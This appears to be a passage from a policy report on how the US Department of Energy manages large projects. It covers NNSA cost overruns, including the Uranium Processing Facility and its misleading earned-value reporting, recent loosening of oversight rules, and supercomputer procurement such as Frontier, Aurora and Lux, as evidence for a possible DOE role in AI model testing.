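| CD-0, mission need | A gap in what DOE can do, without naming a building to fill it | Rough range |
| CD-1, alternative selection | One option out of several that the project team has compared | Preliminary range |
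| CD-2, performance baseline | A fixed cost, completion date and scope | Baseline |
| CD-3, start of construction | Building work and major purchases | Baseline |
| CD-4, start of operations or completion | Handing the finished facility to its users | Close to the final cost |

According to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, the deputy secretary of energy decided on projects costing $750 million or more, an under secretary on those from $100 million, and the head of a programme office on those from $50 million. Each could delegate the decision to a less senior official. For projects costing more than $100 million, independent estimators made their own cost estimates before the baseline decision and before construction, and specialists from outside the project reviewed the work at least once a year.

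GAO measures overruns against a project's baseline, which it describes as NNSA's commitment to Congress. NNSA approves the baseline in the same step as the start of construction. The baseline cost already includes "management reserve" for risks that are the contractor's responsibility and "contingency" for risks outside the contractor's control, such as new regulations or funding below the expected level. A project that overruns its baseline has therefore spent these reserves as well as the rest of its budget.

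After the baseline decision, the contractor reports progress using earned value management, which compares the work done with the work planned and the money spent. If a contractor has spent $60 million to finish tasks budgeted at $50 million, it is $10 million over cost. If it should by then have finished tasks budgeted at $55 million, it is also $5 million of work behind schedule. Its supervisors can see both problems long before the building is due. The method works only if the contractor ties each task to a budget and reports honestly when the task is finished.

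If a project can't meet its baseline, senior officials must end it or approve a new baseline, a step DOE calls rebaselining. NNSA must also notify Congress when it determines that a construction project's cost will pass 125 percent of the original baseline.

### Where the count starts

DOE fixes the baseline years after it starts planning, so the overrun excludes any cost increase before that point. The Uranium Processing Facility is the clearest example. NNSA is building it at the Y-12 complex to process enriched uranium for weapons and naval reactor fuel, and its current approved cost is $10.35 billion. The estimates in the table come from GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), and the percentages are calculated from them without adjusting for inflation.

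| Starting point | Estimate then | Growth to $10.35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2004 | $1.1 billion | 841 percent |
| Top of the 2007 range | $3.5 billion | 196 percent |
| Approved baseline, 2018 | $6.5 billion | 59 percent |
| Revised baseline, December 2024 | $10.35 billion | None |

All four rows describe the same project. The 2004 figure is unfair to NNSA because it was a guess made before anyone had designed the building, but it is also generous because the facility planned then was supposed to do more than the one NNSA is now building. The 2018 baseline, which GAO uses, is the fairest starting point because by then NNSA had a design, an independent check on the price and a commitment to Congress.

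Even so, a project with no reported overrun can have grown in cost and fallen behind schedule before its baseline was set. GAO lists an equipment project in the plutonium building at Los Alamos as exactly on its $1.19 billion baseline. NNSA approved that baseline in November 2024, at about $500 million more than the top of the range it had approved in 2015 and with a completion date almost ten years later. The project had been on hold for nearly six of the intervening years.

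### NNSA's major projects

GAO's February 2026 assessment covers 28 NNSA construction and equipment projects, each costing at least $100 million and together more than $30 billion. Twelve had no baseline yet. On the other 16, overruns rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion between 2023 and June 2025, and cumulative delays grew from nine years to 30.

These totals are not quite comparable because they cover different sets of projects. The 2023 review covered 18 projects with baselines. Five of those were then completed and three newly approved projects were added, leaving 16. Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility also dominate the total, so it helps to separate them from the rest.

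| Projects with baselines, June 2025 | Original baselines | Overrun | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | $14,247 million | $4,823 million | 34 percent |
| Two Uranium Processing Facility buildings | $5,912 million | $3,788 million | 64 percent |
| The other 14 | $8,335 million | $1,035 million | 12 percent |
| Of those 14, the eight with a recorded overrun | $3,333 million | $1,035 million | 31 percent |

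The two buildings account for about 79 percent of the overrun. Without them, NNSA's record looks much more ordinary, with the other 14 projects about $1 billion, or 12 percent, over. But the 12 percent is too low, because it includes six projects whose lack of a recorded overrun is weak evidence of good performance. NNSA was revising the baselines of three of them, and the other three had only just started to report. The eight projects with an established record have a combined overrun of 31 percent.

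NNSA's internal target is to complete 90 percent of its projects within 10 percent of their cost baselines. Of the ten projects with recorded overruns, including the two large buildings, only one was within that margin, and NNSA was already reviewing a new baseline for it.

The 30 years of delay is the combined total for all the projects. The two uranium buildings account for about 12 of those years, but they are being built at the same time, so the plant is about six years late. The other 14 projects add about 18 years. One of them, a group of support buildings for the uranium plant, was running two months early but cost 30 percent more than planned.

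Almost none of the recorded overrun comes from a national laboratory. Los Alamos is the only laboratory with projects among the 16, and its six projects account for $12 million of the overrun. The rest comes from the Y-12 and Pantex plants and the Nevada test site, which are also contractor-run but are not among the 17 laboratories. Little can be concluded from this difference, because four of the six Los Alamos projects were awaiting revised baselines and the other two were new.

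NNSA officials attributed the overruns mainly to weak project management by M&O contractors, poor work by the subcontractors those firms supervise, and higher prices. One Nevada project grew by 48 percent partly because its original estimates for materials and subcontracts were inaccurate. Another is expected to grow by 22 percent partly because its baseline left out necessary work. Officials have some reason to blame contractors for overruns, so the review of the largest case by DOE's project management office, which is separate from NNSA, is a useful check.

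### The Uranium Processing Facility

NNSA began planning the Uranium Processing Facility in 2004 to replace four ageing buildings with one modern plant less than half the size of Y-12's existing enriched uranium facilities. By 2010 the estimate had reached $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion. The US Army Corps of Engineers then challenged that estimate, and in June 2012 NNSA kept the price range but reduced the project's scope, leaving laboratory work, weapon assembly and metal machining in old buildings for at least another 20 years. Two months later it found that the equipment for the remaining plant would not fit in the building, because the contractor had mismanaged its subcontractors' designs. Raising the roof would cost another $540 million.

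In March 2018 the deputy secretary approved a baseline of $6.5 billion, with construction to finish by December 2025 and full operations to begin in 2026. The contractor prepared the site and built an electrical substation for less than the estimates. But once work on the main buildings was under way, the project generally exceeded its cost estimates in about 21 of the 35 months from April 2019 to February 2022 and fell behind schedule in about 29.

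In July 2022 the contractor told NNSA how much more money it would need. DOE had sent its budget request to Congress three months earlier, so NNSA had to ask Congress to move about $200 million from other programmes. The cost estimate rose to between $8.5 billion and $8.95 billion in March 2023, then to $9.34 billion a year later. In December 2024 the deputy secretary approved a new baseline of $10.35 billion, with construction due to finish in January 2032 and full operations planned for 2034.

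NNSA and DOE's project management office identified four root causes:

- **Contractor performance.** Subcontracts cost about $770 million more, around 20 percent of the total increase, as the contractor kept changing its plans to cope with late equipment and materials.
- **The pandemic.** Direct costs such as extra buses and cleaning came to $34.1 million, which is less than 1 percent of the increase. Indirect costs are harder to measure.
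- **Labour and purchasing.** Incentives to recruit and keep scarce construction workers, along with higher purchasing costs, added more than $330 million by July 2022.
- **Budget shortfalls that poor performance caused.** The late warning in 2022 is the main example.

None of this is unusual for a large building site. The more serious finding is that the contractor's earned value system, which DOE had certified in June 2018, did not show DOE or anyone else how large the problem was. The project management office found three reasons for this failure.

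The contractor charged a lot of work to two shared accounts for indirect costs, which grew by $948 million, nearly doubling. It scheduled many tasks, including testing, without budgets, so nobody could track them to completion in the system. The project management office concluded that this practice materially misrepresented the cost and schedule of finished work. The contractor also used 90 percent of its management reserve by April 2021, more than four years before the project's planned end. Spending the reserve early made the gap between planned and actual costs look smaller than it was.

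The same review found little commitment to the reporting system from either the contractor or the government. The NNSA site office, which was supposed to supervise the project, did not hold the contractor to account for ignoring its own procedures. DOE had all the formal rights it needed to correct this, but no federal manager on site insisted on reliable numbers.

By July 2025 NNSA had completed 19 of its 20 corrective actions. The remaining one concerns the unbudgeted tasks, which the contractor may continue to use under an annual exemption. A December 2024 review warned that the schedule for starting up the plant, the riskiest part of the job, again relied heavily on these tasks. It judged the planned date for finishing startup unachievable.

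DOE's choice of new figures also deserves some scepticism. A project's "confidence level" is the estimated chance that it will meet its baseline. NNSA proposed $10.3 billion at 50 percent confidence, the project management office's review arrived at $10.5 billion at 95 percent, and the deputy secretary chose 70 percent. NNSA officials said they wanted a lower level in order to challenge the contractor. If the two estimates are comparable, raising confidence from 50 to 95 percent would add only about 2 percent to the cost, which is hard to believe about a project that had just grown by $3.85 billion. The 2018 baseline had a confidence level of 85 percent. By April 2025, four months after the new baseline, forecasts already showed a $64 million overrun in the indirect accounts.

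GAO's overrun figure does not include all the costs of the delay. NNSA must keep using a uranium building from 1945 that has a leaking roof and predates modern nuclear safety codes. The contractor expects to need about $463 million to run it safely until 2035.

### Plants that have no final price

The 12 projects without baselines do not count towards the $4.8 billion, although some of their estimates have grown far more than those of any project that does. At the Savannah River Site, NNSA is designing a plant to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The plant's approved cost range was $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. NNSA estimated over $22 billion in its budget request for fiscal year 2026 and as much as $25 billion in its request for 2027. The estimate for a lithium plant at Y-12 was once $871 million to $1.5 billion and is now more than $6 billion.

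The cost estimates for those two plants have grown by about $15 billion, measured from the top of each preliminary range and using the $22 billion figure. That is roughly three times the official overrun on all 16 projects with baselines. Preliminary ranges are not commitments, and NNSA changed the plutonium plant's planned scope. But if NNSA approves baselines at the new estimates, the official overrun will not include this growth.

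NNSA has also relaxed the order's safeguards for the plutonium plant. It plans to set the baseline when the design is 60 percent complete, instead of the usual 90, and allows construction to start before then. It made these changes to move faster, because it is legally required to produce pits and is already late. Late design packages from the contractor have so far kept NNSA from making much use of these exceptions, and officials now expect the design to be close to 90 percent complete at the next cost review.

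The plant will occupy the unfinished shell of the mixed-oxide plant, a plutonium fuel plant at the same site. DOE approved a baseline of $4.8 billion for the fuel plant in 2007. By 2016 the department estimated that it would cost about $17 billion and be finished in 2048. NNSA ended the project in 2018.

### Cleanup projects, large and small

EM's largest construction project is the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at Hanford, which is meant to turn radioactive tank waste into glass. It has been under construction for more than 20 years. GAO's March 2026 review of cleanup puts the plant's cost at $18.5 billion, up $1.7 billion since 2022, and its schedule more than four years behind the previous one. That estimate excludes building and starting up the part that will treat the most radioactive waste, which EM officials say could cost up to $14 billion more.

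About 85 percent of EM's $8.5 billion budget in fiscal year 2025 went to "operations activities" rather than projects. These activities include treating groundwater, taking down buildings and maintaining sites, and Order 413.3B does not govern them. Cost estimates for the largest of them have risen by about $75 billion since 2022, and Hanford's tank waste accounts for $68 billion of that. EM officials told GAO that they expect a 2024 settlement with regulators to lower the Hanford figure, and that they already knew about the increases and had included them in other estimates for Congress. This explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because it means EM was keeping two sets of estimates that did not agree. For six of the 13 activities GAO examined, headquarters and the site gave different current estimates, and headquarters could not always explain why.

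However, five of the six large projects that EM completed between GAO's 2022 and 2026 reviews cost less and finished earlier than planned. Those five were originally estimated at $1,048 million and cost $860 million, 18 percent less. The sixth, the demolition of a plutonium plant at Hanford, was estimated at $73 million and cost $204 million. Together, the six projects cost about 5 percent less than estimated.

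Much of the work in EM's five successful projects was familiar and had a clear end. Two projects built storage units for treated waste at Savannah River, the seventh, eighth and ninth in a series. Another built cells for a waste landfill, and another installed a system to remove caesium from tank waste. The fifth demolished a large, contaminated industrial building at Hanford, though workers there could not be sure what they would find. The successes were also much smaller than the failures. The largest was estimated at $285 million, about a sixty-fifth of the price of the waste treatment plant.

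### The Office of Science builds differently

The Office of Science had 38 active projects at its ten laboratories in January 2026, with a combined estimated cost of $12.1 billion to $16.6 billion. They include the $590 million replacement of an X-ray source at Berkeley and a $272 million upgrade that doubles the power of a neutron source at Oak Ridge. The average project costs less than half a billion dollars, and few involve the kind of nuclear hazard that raises costs at Y-12.

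In 2008 GAO found that DOE's Office of Science had kept most of its projects within budget and on schedule, and a year later GAO took the office off its High-Risk List. GAO gave part of the credit to frequent reviews by independent specialists, who found problems before they affected cost or schedule. DOE largely exempted the office from Order 413.3B in 2011, but officials say the office still follows the order's principles, and it still reports its data to the department.

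The exemption is a useful example of trust that an office has to earn. Under the order's 2026 replacement, a programme office can qualify only if it completes 90 percent of its projects, on a three-year average, within 10 percent of their original cost and schedule. The deputy secretary must withdraw the exemption if the office stops meeting the conditions. NNSA sets itself the same 90 percent standard and misses it. However, GAO's 2008 finding is old, and the office has had some trouble since.

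The Office of Science's main problem has been the Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility, through which Fermilab will send a beam of neutrinos, particles that barely interact with matter, to detectors deep underground in South Dakota. The estimate was under $2 billion in 2015 and had passed $3 billion by 2022, and DOE split the work into separate projects so that each could proceed at its own pace. The facility involves no plutonium, but digging caverns a mile down and filling them with liquid argon is a one-of-a-kind job. The Office of Science seems to be good at the kind of project it does often, but the neutrino facility suggests that it has no special protection against the problems of very large, unfamiliar ones.

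### Loosening the rules

On 21 March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued a memorandum to streamline project management at the contractor-run laboratories. It allowed officials to delegate critical decisions further down for projects up to $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, it limited independent reviews to specific decision points as long as the project was being executed successfully, but it did not define successful execution. It left the rules for projects above $1 billion unchanged.

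GAO counted 80 active projects at the laboratories and NNSA's other sites in January 2026. The first change could affect 41 of them and the second another 25. Neither change applied to the 14 most expensive projects, which include those with the largest overruns described above.

DOE's offices applied the memorandum quite differently. The Office of Science gave laboratory directors, who are contractor employees, authority over 20 projects at nine laboratories, with a combined value of at most about $2.8 billion. It kept eight other projects of similar size under federal control because of staff shortages, poor performance, unsettled plans or nuclear hazards. Fifteen of the 20 had already started construction and another was finished, so the directors had few of the biggest decisions left to make.

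NNSA extended the memorandum to its production plants but declined to delegate any decisions to contractors. Its lawyers had advised that approving a project is an inherently governmental function, which only federal officials may perform. Two parts of the department therefore disagree on a legal question that would certainly come up if a laboratory took on an official role in AI. NNSA did cut back its reviews, and in September 2025 it obtained permission to combine some decisions and hold fewer independent reviews before them. EM also plans to limit reviews, and the nuclear energy office delegated two of its three smaller projects at Idaho.

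There is a reasonable case for the change. Science officials told GAO that laboratory directors were already checking the same documents that went to Washington for approval, so the second check mostly added time. NNSA officials said that badly coordinated reviews could delay projects. Fewer reviews of projects in good shape would also free reviewers for projects in trouble.

GAO warned that giving decisions to contractors could reduce federal oversight, and that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and let problems grow unnoticed. Regular reviews by outside specialists, which GAO had credited for the Office of Science's success, are most at risk because they are not tied to a decision point and so could disappear for many projects. The Uranium Processing Facility suggests that the danger is real, but it only partly supports adding more reviews, because that project already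 had plenty. Its reviewers eventually found the misleading data, which the managers on site had not acted on.

GAO also found that nobody had set goals for the change or planned to measure whether it saved money or time. DOE agreed to do both by the end of September 2027, comparing streamlined projects with similar ones under the older procedures. The comparison will be hard to interpret because officials gave laboratories the projects that looked safest and kept the troubled ones, so the streamlined group would probably do better even if the change had no effect.

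In March 2026, officials told GAO that work on rewriting Order 413.3B was on hold and had no end date. On 5 August, less than three weeks after GAO published its review, DOE approved the replacement, Order 413.3C, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026).

The new order lets federal officials delegate authority over a project under $300 million to the contractor at any M&O laboratory, site or plant. It also goes further than the memorandum's section on delegation by allowing a contractor with a good record to receive authority over a more expensive project if the work is relatively low in risk. The order gives standard commercial construction as an example, and a large AI data centre might well fit that description.

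The replacement does not change existing contracts until DOE amends them, but that can happen quickly. Fermilab's contract included the new order by 18 August. DOE announced a wider revision of laboratory directives that month. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presented the reforms as a response to decades of recommendations, including GAO's, and promised to preserve strong oversight.

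Whether DOE can keep that promise depends partly on who is left to oversee the work. The Office of Project Management, which uncovered the misleading data at Y-12 and is responsible for the order, lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025, according to GAO. Officials at nine of 11 cleanup sites told GAO they had lost key staff since January 2025, and officials at four said vacancies could weaken their supervision of contractors or projects. Delegating decisions makes sense when it gives the people who used to make them more time for difficult cases, but that reason doesn't apply if those people have left.

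### What nuclear buildings can predict

Supporters of a larger role for DOE can fairly object that its record of building uranium plants is weak evidence of how it would manage other projects. The plants are one of a kind and must meet strict nuclear codes, and only a few firms can supply them. A programme to test AI models would need computers, secure offices and skilled people, but no buildings that must contain molten uranium during an earthquake.

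Figures for other large projects give the objection some support. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who has collected data on thousands of projects worldwide, and the journalist Dan Gardner list average cost overruns by project type in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). Nuclear waste storage has the highest average, at about 240 percent, and nuclear power stations average about 120 percent. Defence projects average just over 50 percent and ordinary buildings about 60 percent. Solar power stations, which repeat the same simple unit thousands of times, average about 1 percent.

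Compared with those averages, neither NNSA's 34 percent nor the 64 percent for the two uranium buildings looks like unusual incompetence. The comparison is rough because Flyvbjerg's averages cover finished projects and exclude inflation, while many of NNSA's projects are years from completion and could easily get worse. A DOE baseline should also be easier to meet than most budgets because it includes reserves.

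DOE's own projects fit this pattern too. Its best results come from work it repeats, such as storage units and electrical substations, and its worst from plants that nobody has built before. But overruns are not limited to nuclear processing plants. Three new laboratory buildings for explosives at Pantex are 32 percent over their baseline, and a project to shrink the high-security area at Y-12 is 66 percent over.

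IT projects also tend to overrun, by about 73 percent on average in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's list, which is more than ordinary buildings do. If DOE built an AI testing centre from scratch, with new software, new methods and requirements that changed every year, that figure might be a better guide than the storage units at Savannah River. The outlook would be much better if DOE rented or extended computing that it already knows how to run.

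The lesson about information applies outside nuclear work more readily than the lesson about price does. At Y-12, DOE could inspect everything, had certified the contractor's reporting system and kept a federal office on the site, yet the size of the problem still surprised it. AI evaluation results are harder to check than a concrete building, and federal staff would depend even more on the contractor to explain them.

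## Supercomputer programmes as a closer comparison with AI

A supercomputer resembles a frontier AI project much more than a uranium plant does. Supercomputers consist of thousands of computers, called nodes, that work together on one problem, and in most modern machines graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. AI companies train their models on the same kind of chip, buy it from the same few suppliers and compete for many of the same engineers. DOE also gets regular practice at buying these machines. Oak Ridge has installed seven flagship computers since 2004, and each of the last four was the world's fastest in its day, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*.

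The usual ranking of supercomputers is the TOP500, which comes out twice a year and measures speed in exaflops, or quintillions of calculations per second. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that DOE machines hold second, third and fourth place in the November 2026 list: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. James's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026) reports that El Capitan lost first place in June to a Chinese machine that uses no GPUs.

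The Top500 ranking is a poor guide to who has the most computing power for AI. It rests on a single benchmark, LINPACK, and as ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?* points out, it includes only machines whose owners run the benchmark and submit the result. Most AI companies don't do this. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten from a large AI company.

### How DOE buys a supercomputer

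The laboratories often buy together. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore issued a joint request for proposals in 2014, under the name CORAL, and another in 2018. Each request described the scientific programs the new machines had to run and how fast. Companies bid, laboratory staff evaluated the bids, and each laboratory then negotiated its own purchase. The laboratory's operator signs the contract, so the computer company is the laboratory's subcontractor and deals mostly with its staff. Under the 2014 request, Argonne and Oak Ridge also had to choose different designs, so that one supplier's failure could not stop both.

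DOE orders its supercomputers years before delivery, usually with chips that nobody has made yet. To reduce the risk, it pays for some of the suppliers' research in advance. According to *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe, 2025), DOE's PathForward programme spent more than $280 million over four years on six companies (Intel, AMD, Nvidia, IBM, HPE and Cray), which covered 40 to 50 percent of the cost themselves. Kothe, a former director of the project, traces several parts of the later machines to this money, including AMD's node design and the network that connects the nodes.

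The laboratories and suppliers also practise "co-design". Laboratory scientists run their programs on early hardware and tell the supplier what slows them down, and the supplier tells them what to expect from the finished machine. Both sides can change their plans before the design is final.

Suppliers are paid as they reach milestones, such as a finished design or a working prototype. The six companies in PathForward met all 267 of theirs, but Kothe thinks more flexible milestones would have given both sides better value, for instance by allowing more work on new kinds of memory. When the full machine arrives, the laboratory runs acceptance tests of its functions, speed and stability under real work. The supplier gets the rest of its money only when the machine passes.

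This arrangement addresses some of the problems at the Uranium Processing Facility. The supplier agrees to a price and bears much of the cost of its own delays, whereas DOE reimburses the operator of a weapons plant for nearly everything. Acceptance tests are also hard to manipulate, because they measure whether the computer reaches an agreed speed. AI evaluation has no such clear test, so DOE could probably use this method much more easily to buy AI hardware than to buy AI safety work.

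### The Exascale Computing Project

DOE began the Exascale Computing Project (ECP) in 2016 to prepare scientific software for the first machines above one exaflop. ECP's *Foundations to National Progress* describes it as a seven-year, $1.8 billion software project. The laboratories paid for the machines (Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan) separately, though officials often mention them together with ECP, so the project's good financial record doesn't include the cost of building them.

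The project ran for more than three years before it had an approved baseline. Independent reviewers examined it in December 2019, and a DOE under secretary approved its cost, schedule and scope on 25 February 2020, according to Department of Energy (2021) performance records. The approved total cost was $1,812.3 million.

At the final review on 17 April 2024, reviewers agreed that ECP had met its goals and would finish within its budget. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024), the last director's closing report, put the project $29.9 million under its planned cost and exactly on its revised schedule. Managers had made 366 formal changes to the plan since the baseline, worth $107.3 million. More than half of that money paid for two three-month extensions, which ECP needed because its teams got access to the new machines late. The project absorbed the delay without exceeding its total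 budget.

The project also had technical goals, each with a pass mark:

| Goal | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 scientific applications perform at least 50 times better | 6 | 10 |
| 14 other applications solve a set problem at exascale | 7 | 12 |
| 76 software products work together with other software | 34 of 68 points | 63.5 points |
| Suppliers meet their PathForward milestones | 214 of 267 | 267 |

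The results far exceeded the modest pass marks, and dozens of outside experts checked the claims about software. The fiftyfold gains came from both better programs and much faster hardware, so they aren't all due to ECP. But one program that simulates particle accelerators improved more than 500-fold on Frontier compared with its 2016 version, much more than the new hardware alone could plausibly explain.

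Kothe's account of the project's weaknesses is useful because he had good reason to be proud of the project. He tentatively estimates that unneeded requirements from Order 413.3B added about 10 percent to its cost and time. The added cost would be around $180 million. The leaders largely stopped their normal work for two or three months before each review. Staff treated the 2016 mission statement as fixed, although the field was changing quickly.

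The most important change was in AI. ECP's leaders took six months to persuade their DOE sponsors to start any formal AI work, and Kothe thinks the project spent less than 5 percent of its money on AI, even as the field grew rapidly. Once DOE agreed, the work started quickly. ECP gave eight laboratories $500,000 each and told them to organise themselves and choose a leader, and he reports that this worked. The laboratories could evidently move fast when their sponsors let them, but the project's structure made people slow to notice that its priorities were out of date.

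ECP also ended without a successor. Diachin reported that only about half of the application teams kept at least half of their ECP funding, and that the project lost key people and staff were distracted because there was no coordinated plan. In *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*, Taylor (2023) described an advisory committee's fear that laboratory staff would leave for private companies, and the laboratories' pitch for an AI programme several times the size of ECP. Rick Stevens, who helped to lead that effort from Argonne, told Senate staff that DOE "is probably not the right organization" to lead on monitoring and regulating AI.

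### Frontier arrives and Aurora slips

Oak Ridge announced in May 2019 that Cray would build Frontier with AMD chips, under a contract worth more than $600 million. HPE bought Cray later that year. The hardware arrived in 2021, as planned, but getting it to work took longer. Scott Atchley, Oak Ridge's chief technology officer, told ITPro that shortly before the deadline for the June 2022 ranking the machine was running at about half the expected speed and nobody knew why. He began to wonder whether the laboratory had bought the wrong machine. Changing one line of software eventually fixed the problem, and Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 to pass an exaflop.

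All of ECP's teams had access to the full Frontier machine from April 2023, almost a year after the record. By the end of 2023 they had used about 10.1 million node-hours on it, and all 16 Office of Science applications that met ECP's performance goals did so on Frontier. A year's delay between a record and routine use seems normal for new hardware at this scale, but it would matter more for an AI programme because a leading model can be out of date within a year.

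Aurora had a much worse history. In April 2015, DOE announced it as a 0.18-exaflop machine due in 2018, built around a future Intel processor called Knights Hill. Intel cancelled the processor in 2017. DOE kept Intel as the supplier but replanned Aurora as a machine more than five times as fast, due in 2021. Argonne signed the contract in the summer of 2018, according to Department of Energy (2019) progress records, before Oak Ridge had its contract for Frontier. At that point Aurora was supposed to be the country's first exascale computer.

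In 2020 Intel announced that the new chip-making process Aurora's GPUs depended on was about a year behind. Installation finished in June 2023, and ECP's teams got the full system that November. In May 2024, Aurora reached 1.01 exaflops using 87 percent of its hardware, while engineers were still working on faults in its storage, network and other components. ECP's teams had used only about 411,000 node-hours on it by then. They had written their programs to run on several kinds of GPU, so the delay didn't stop their work, but Aurora contributed little to ECP's results.

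Intel was responsible for the cancelled processor and the late chip-making process. DOE made smaller mistakes. It ordered two designs in a row that depended on technology Intel had not yet produced, and after the first one failed, it gave Intel a harder job without reopening the competition. That decision was defensible, because a new competition could have taken a year or more and very few companies could have bid. DOE also deserves credit for requiring different designs at the two laboratories, which kept Intel's delays from affecting Frontier and meant the United States still had an exascale machine in 2022.

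Intel seems to have paid for part of the failure. In late 2021 it announced a $300 million charge in its federal business, which the trade press linked to Aurora. DOE lost time and scientists lost access, but the price didn't rise as sharply as it did at Y-12.

El Capitan, the third machine, was for nuclear weapons work. NNSA first had to upgrade the power and mechanical systems of Livermore's computing centre, and finished doing so in 2022. Engineers were installing the computer in May 2024, and it took first place in the Top500 rankings that November. It was available for open science only briefly before Livermore moved it to classified work. *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, in The Vanguard USA, reported that El Capitan's speed was 1.809 exaflops in November 2026, compared with 2.198 for the Chinese machine in first place.

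### Sharing machines with chip makers

In October 2025, DOE announced two more computers for Oak Ridge, both built by HPE with AMD chips. Discovery is a conventional purchase to succeed Frontier. Lux is the first major new machine for the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to use AI in science, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented it as a new type of partnership. Wright described Discovery, but not Lux, as the result of a competitive procurement.

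The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs Lux for DOE and describes the arrangement on its user page. AMD invests alongside DOE, and it is less clear who legally owns the machine than who operates it. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The other half are for paying users, including AMD, which will use some of the time for development and testing. An outside customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, a fifth of the time for sale in that period. Lux can therefore have at most five such customers at once, and fewer after AMD has taken its share.

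The Department of Energy put the combined cost of Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion in public and private money. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* adds that HPE contributed $37 million in kind. The total covers two very different machines and several investors, so it doesn't show what taxpayers paid for either machine.

Lux was due in early 2026. In July it was still under construction, and StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gave October as the expected start of the first projects. It opened on 16 November. MeriTalk reported DOE's claim that the partnership model would cut the time to build a supercomputer from years to months. Lux took almost 13 months, so the claim is roughly true on a generous reading, but the machine still opened well behind schedule.

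The partnership may not be the main reason for the speed. Lux has only about 4,000 GPUs, all of a model AMD was already selling, and it shares Frontier's existing storage system. Discovery needs chips that AMD was still developing when DOE announced the order. Buying a small machine with chips already on sale would be faster under almost any contract, and DOE could have held a short competition for one.

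The other recent machines are at different stages:

| Machine | Announced | Promised | Main source of money | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna, Berkeley (Dell and Nvidia) | May 2025 | 2026 | DOE | Yes |
| Lux, Oak Ridge (AMD and HPE) | October 2025 | Early 2026; opened in November | DOE and AMD | Apparently not |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge (AMD and HPE) | October 2025 | Delivery in 2028 | Public and private | Yes |
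| Genesis Mission centre, Argonne (Nvidia) | July 2026, as a request for ideas | No date | Private investors | None so far for the GPU supplier |

Verdict reports that researchers will probably not use Discovery until 2029, more than three years after it was announced. Frontier took about as long, so the ordinary purchasing method has not become noticeably faster.

Nvidia also announced seven machines for DOE in the same week as Lux, five at Argonne and two at Los Alamos. The largest, Solstice, was supposed to have 100,000 GPUs at Argonne. In July 2026, Argonne published a request for information about a national centre of the same size, again with Nvidia as a partner. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private finance over 18 months. The new centre may well be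 Solstice under a different name, but even if it is, Argonne was still asking who might finance 100,000 GPUs nine months after Nvidia's announcement.

Private finance would also change the GOCO arrangement. DOE controls its laboratories partly because it owns what is in them. If investors own the computers, DOE's right to use them, inspect them or reassign them to urgent government work will depend on what it negotiates at the start with companies that could rent the same hardware to someone else.

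### Private companies build bigger and faster

DOE's largest computers are small by the standards of the AI industry. The table compares them with Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. By 2026 Colossus was no longer unusually large.

| Machine | GPUs | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | About 38,000 | 47 months from announcement to use by all ECP teams |
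| Aurora, second design | About 64,000 | Just over five years from contract to use by all ECP teams |
| Lux | About 4,000 | Almost 13 months from announcement to opening |
| Colossus, first phase | 100,000 | About four months to build, according to xAI |

The times aren't strictly comparable. xAI's figure covers construction only, and the company put its computers in an existing factory and bought chips already on the market. Frontier's figure includes the development of new hardware. A GPU from 2021 also does much less AI work than one from 2024, so comparing chip counts overstates the AI capacity of DOE's older machines.

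Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora each draw between about 25 and 40 megawatts when they run the TOP500 benchmark, while the largest AI companies now build sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. Argonne says its planned centre would be the world's largest AI computing resource "dedicated to science, engineering and medicine". It needs that qualification because xAI had that many GPUs two years earlier.

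The gap is mostly about money. The DOE office that pays for the Office of Science's computers had an annual budget of roughly $1 billion in 2023, so the first phase of the Argonne centre would cost about six years of that budget. Congress could appropriate more, but ECP, at $1.8 billion over seven years, was a large programme by DOE's standards. Better purchasing rules would not close a gap of that size, and the partnership model closes it only by letting private companies decide how much to build and on what terms.

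How much this matters depends on whether the job is training a model or testing one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of recent GPUs for months, and DOE has no machine of its own that is well suited to this. Testing takes far fewer because the model is already built. A few thousand GPUs, about as many as Lux has, could support a serious testing programme if DOE reserved them for it. At present, the Genesis Mission's scientists and AMD's customers have first claim on Lux's computing time.

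A testing programme would also have to protect the models, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's permission. Lux, like Frontier, operates under security controls that DOE calls "Moderate", which allow export-controlled data. Oak Ridge plans to add stronger controls for military technical data and health records. These rules suit an open research facility whose users include outside companies, but they were not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model worth billions of dollars. El Capitan has much stronger protection on a classified network, though a developer's engineers would need clearances to help with tests there.

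## What expert panels say about too much and too little oversight

GAO usually advises DOE to supervise its contractors more, with clearer criteria, better records and more independent estimates. Outside expert panels have studied the laboratories repeatedly since the 1990s, and most have concluded that DOE already supervises them too much. A government planning to give the laboratories new work on AI would therefore get seemingly opposite advice from its auditors and its advisers.

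### Six reviews from 1995 to 2015

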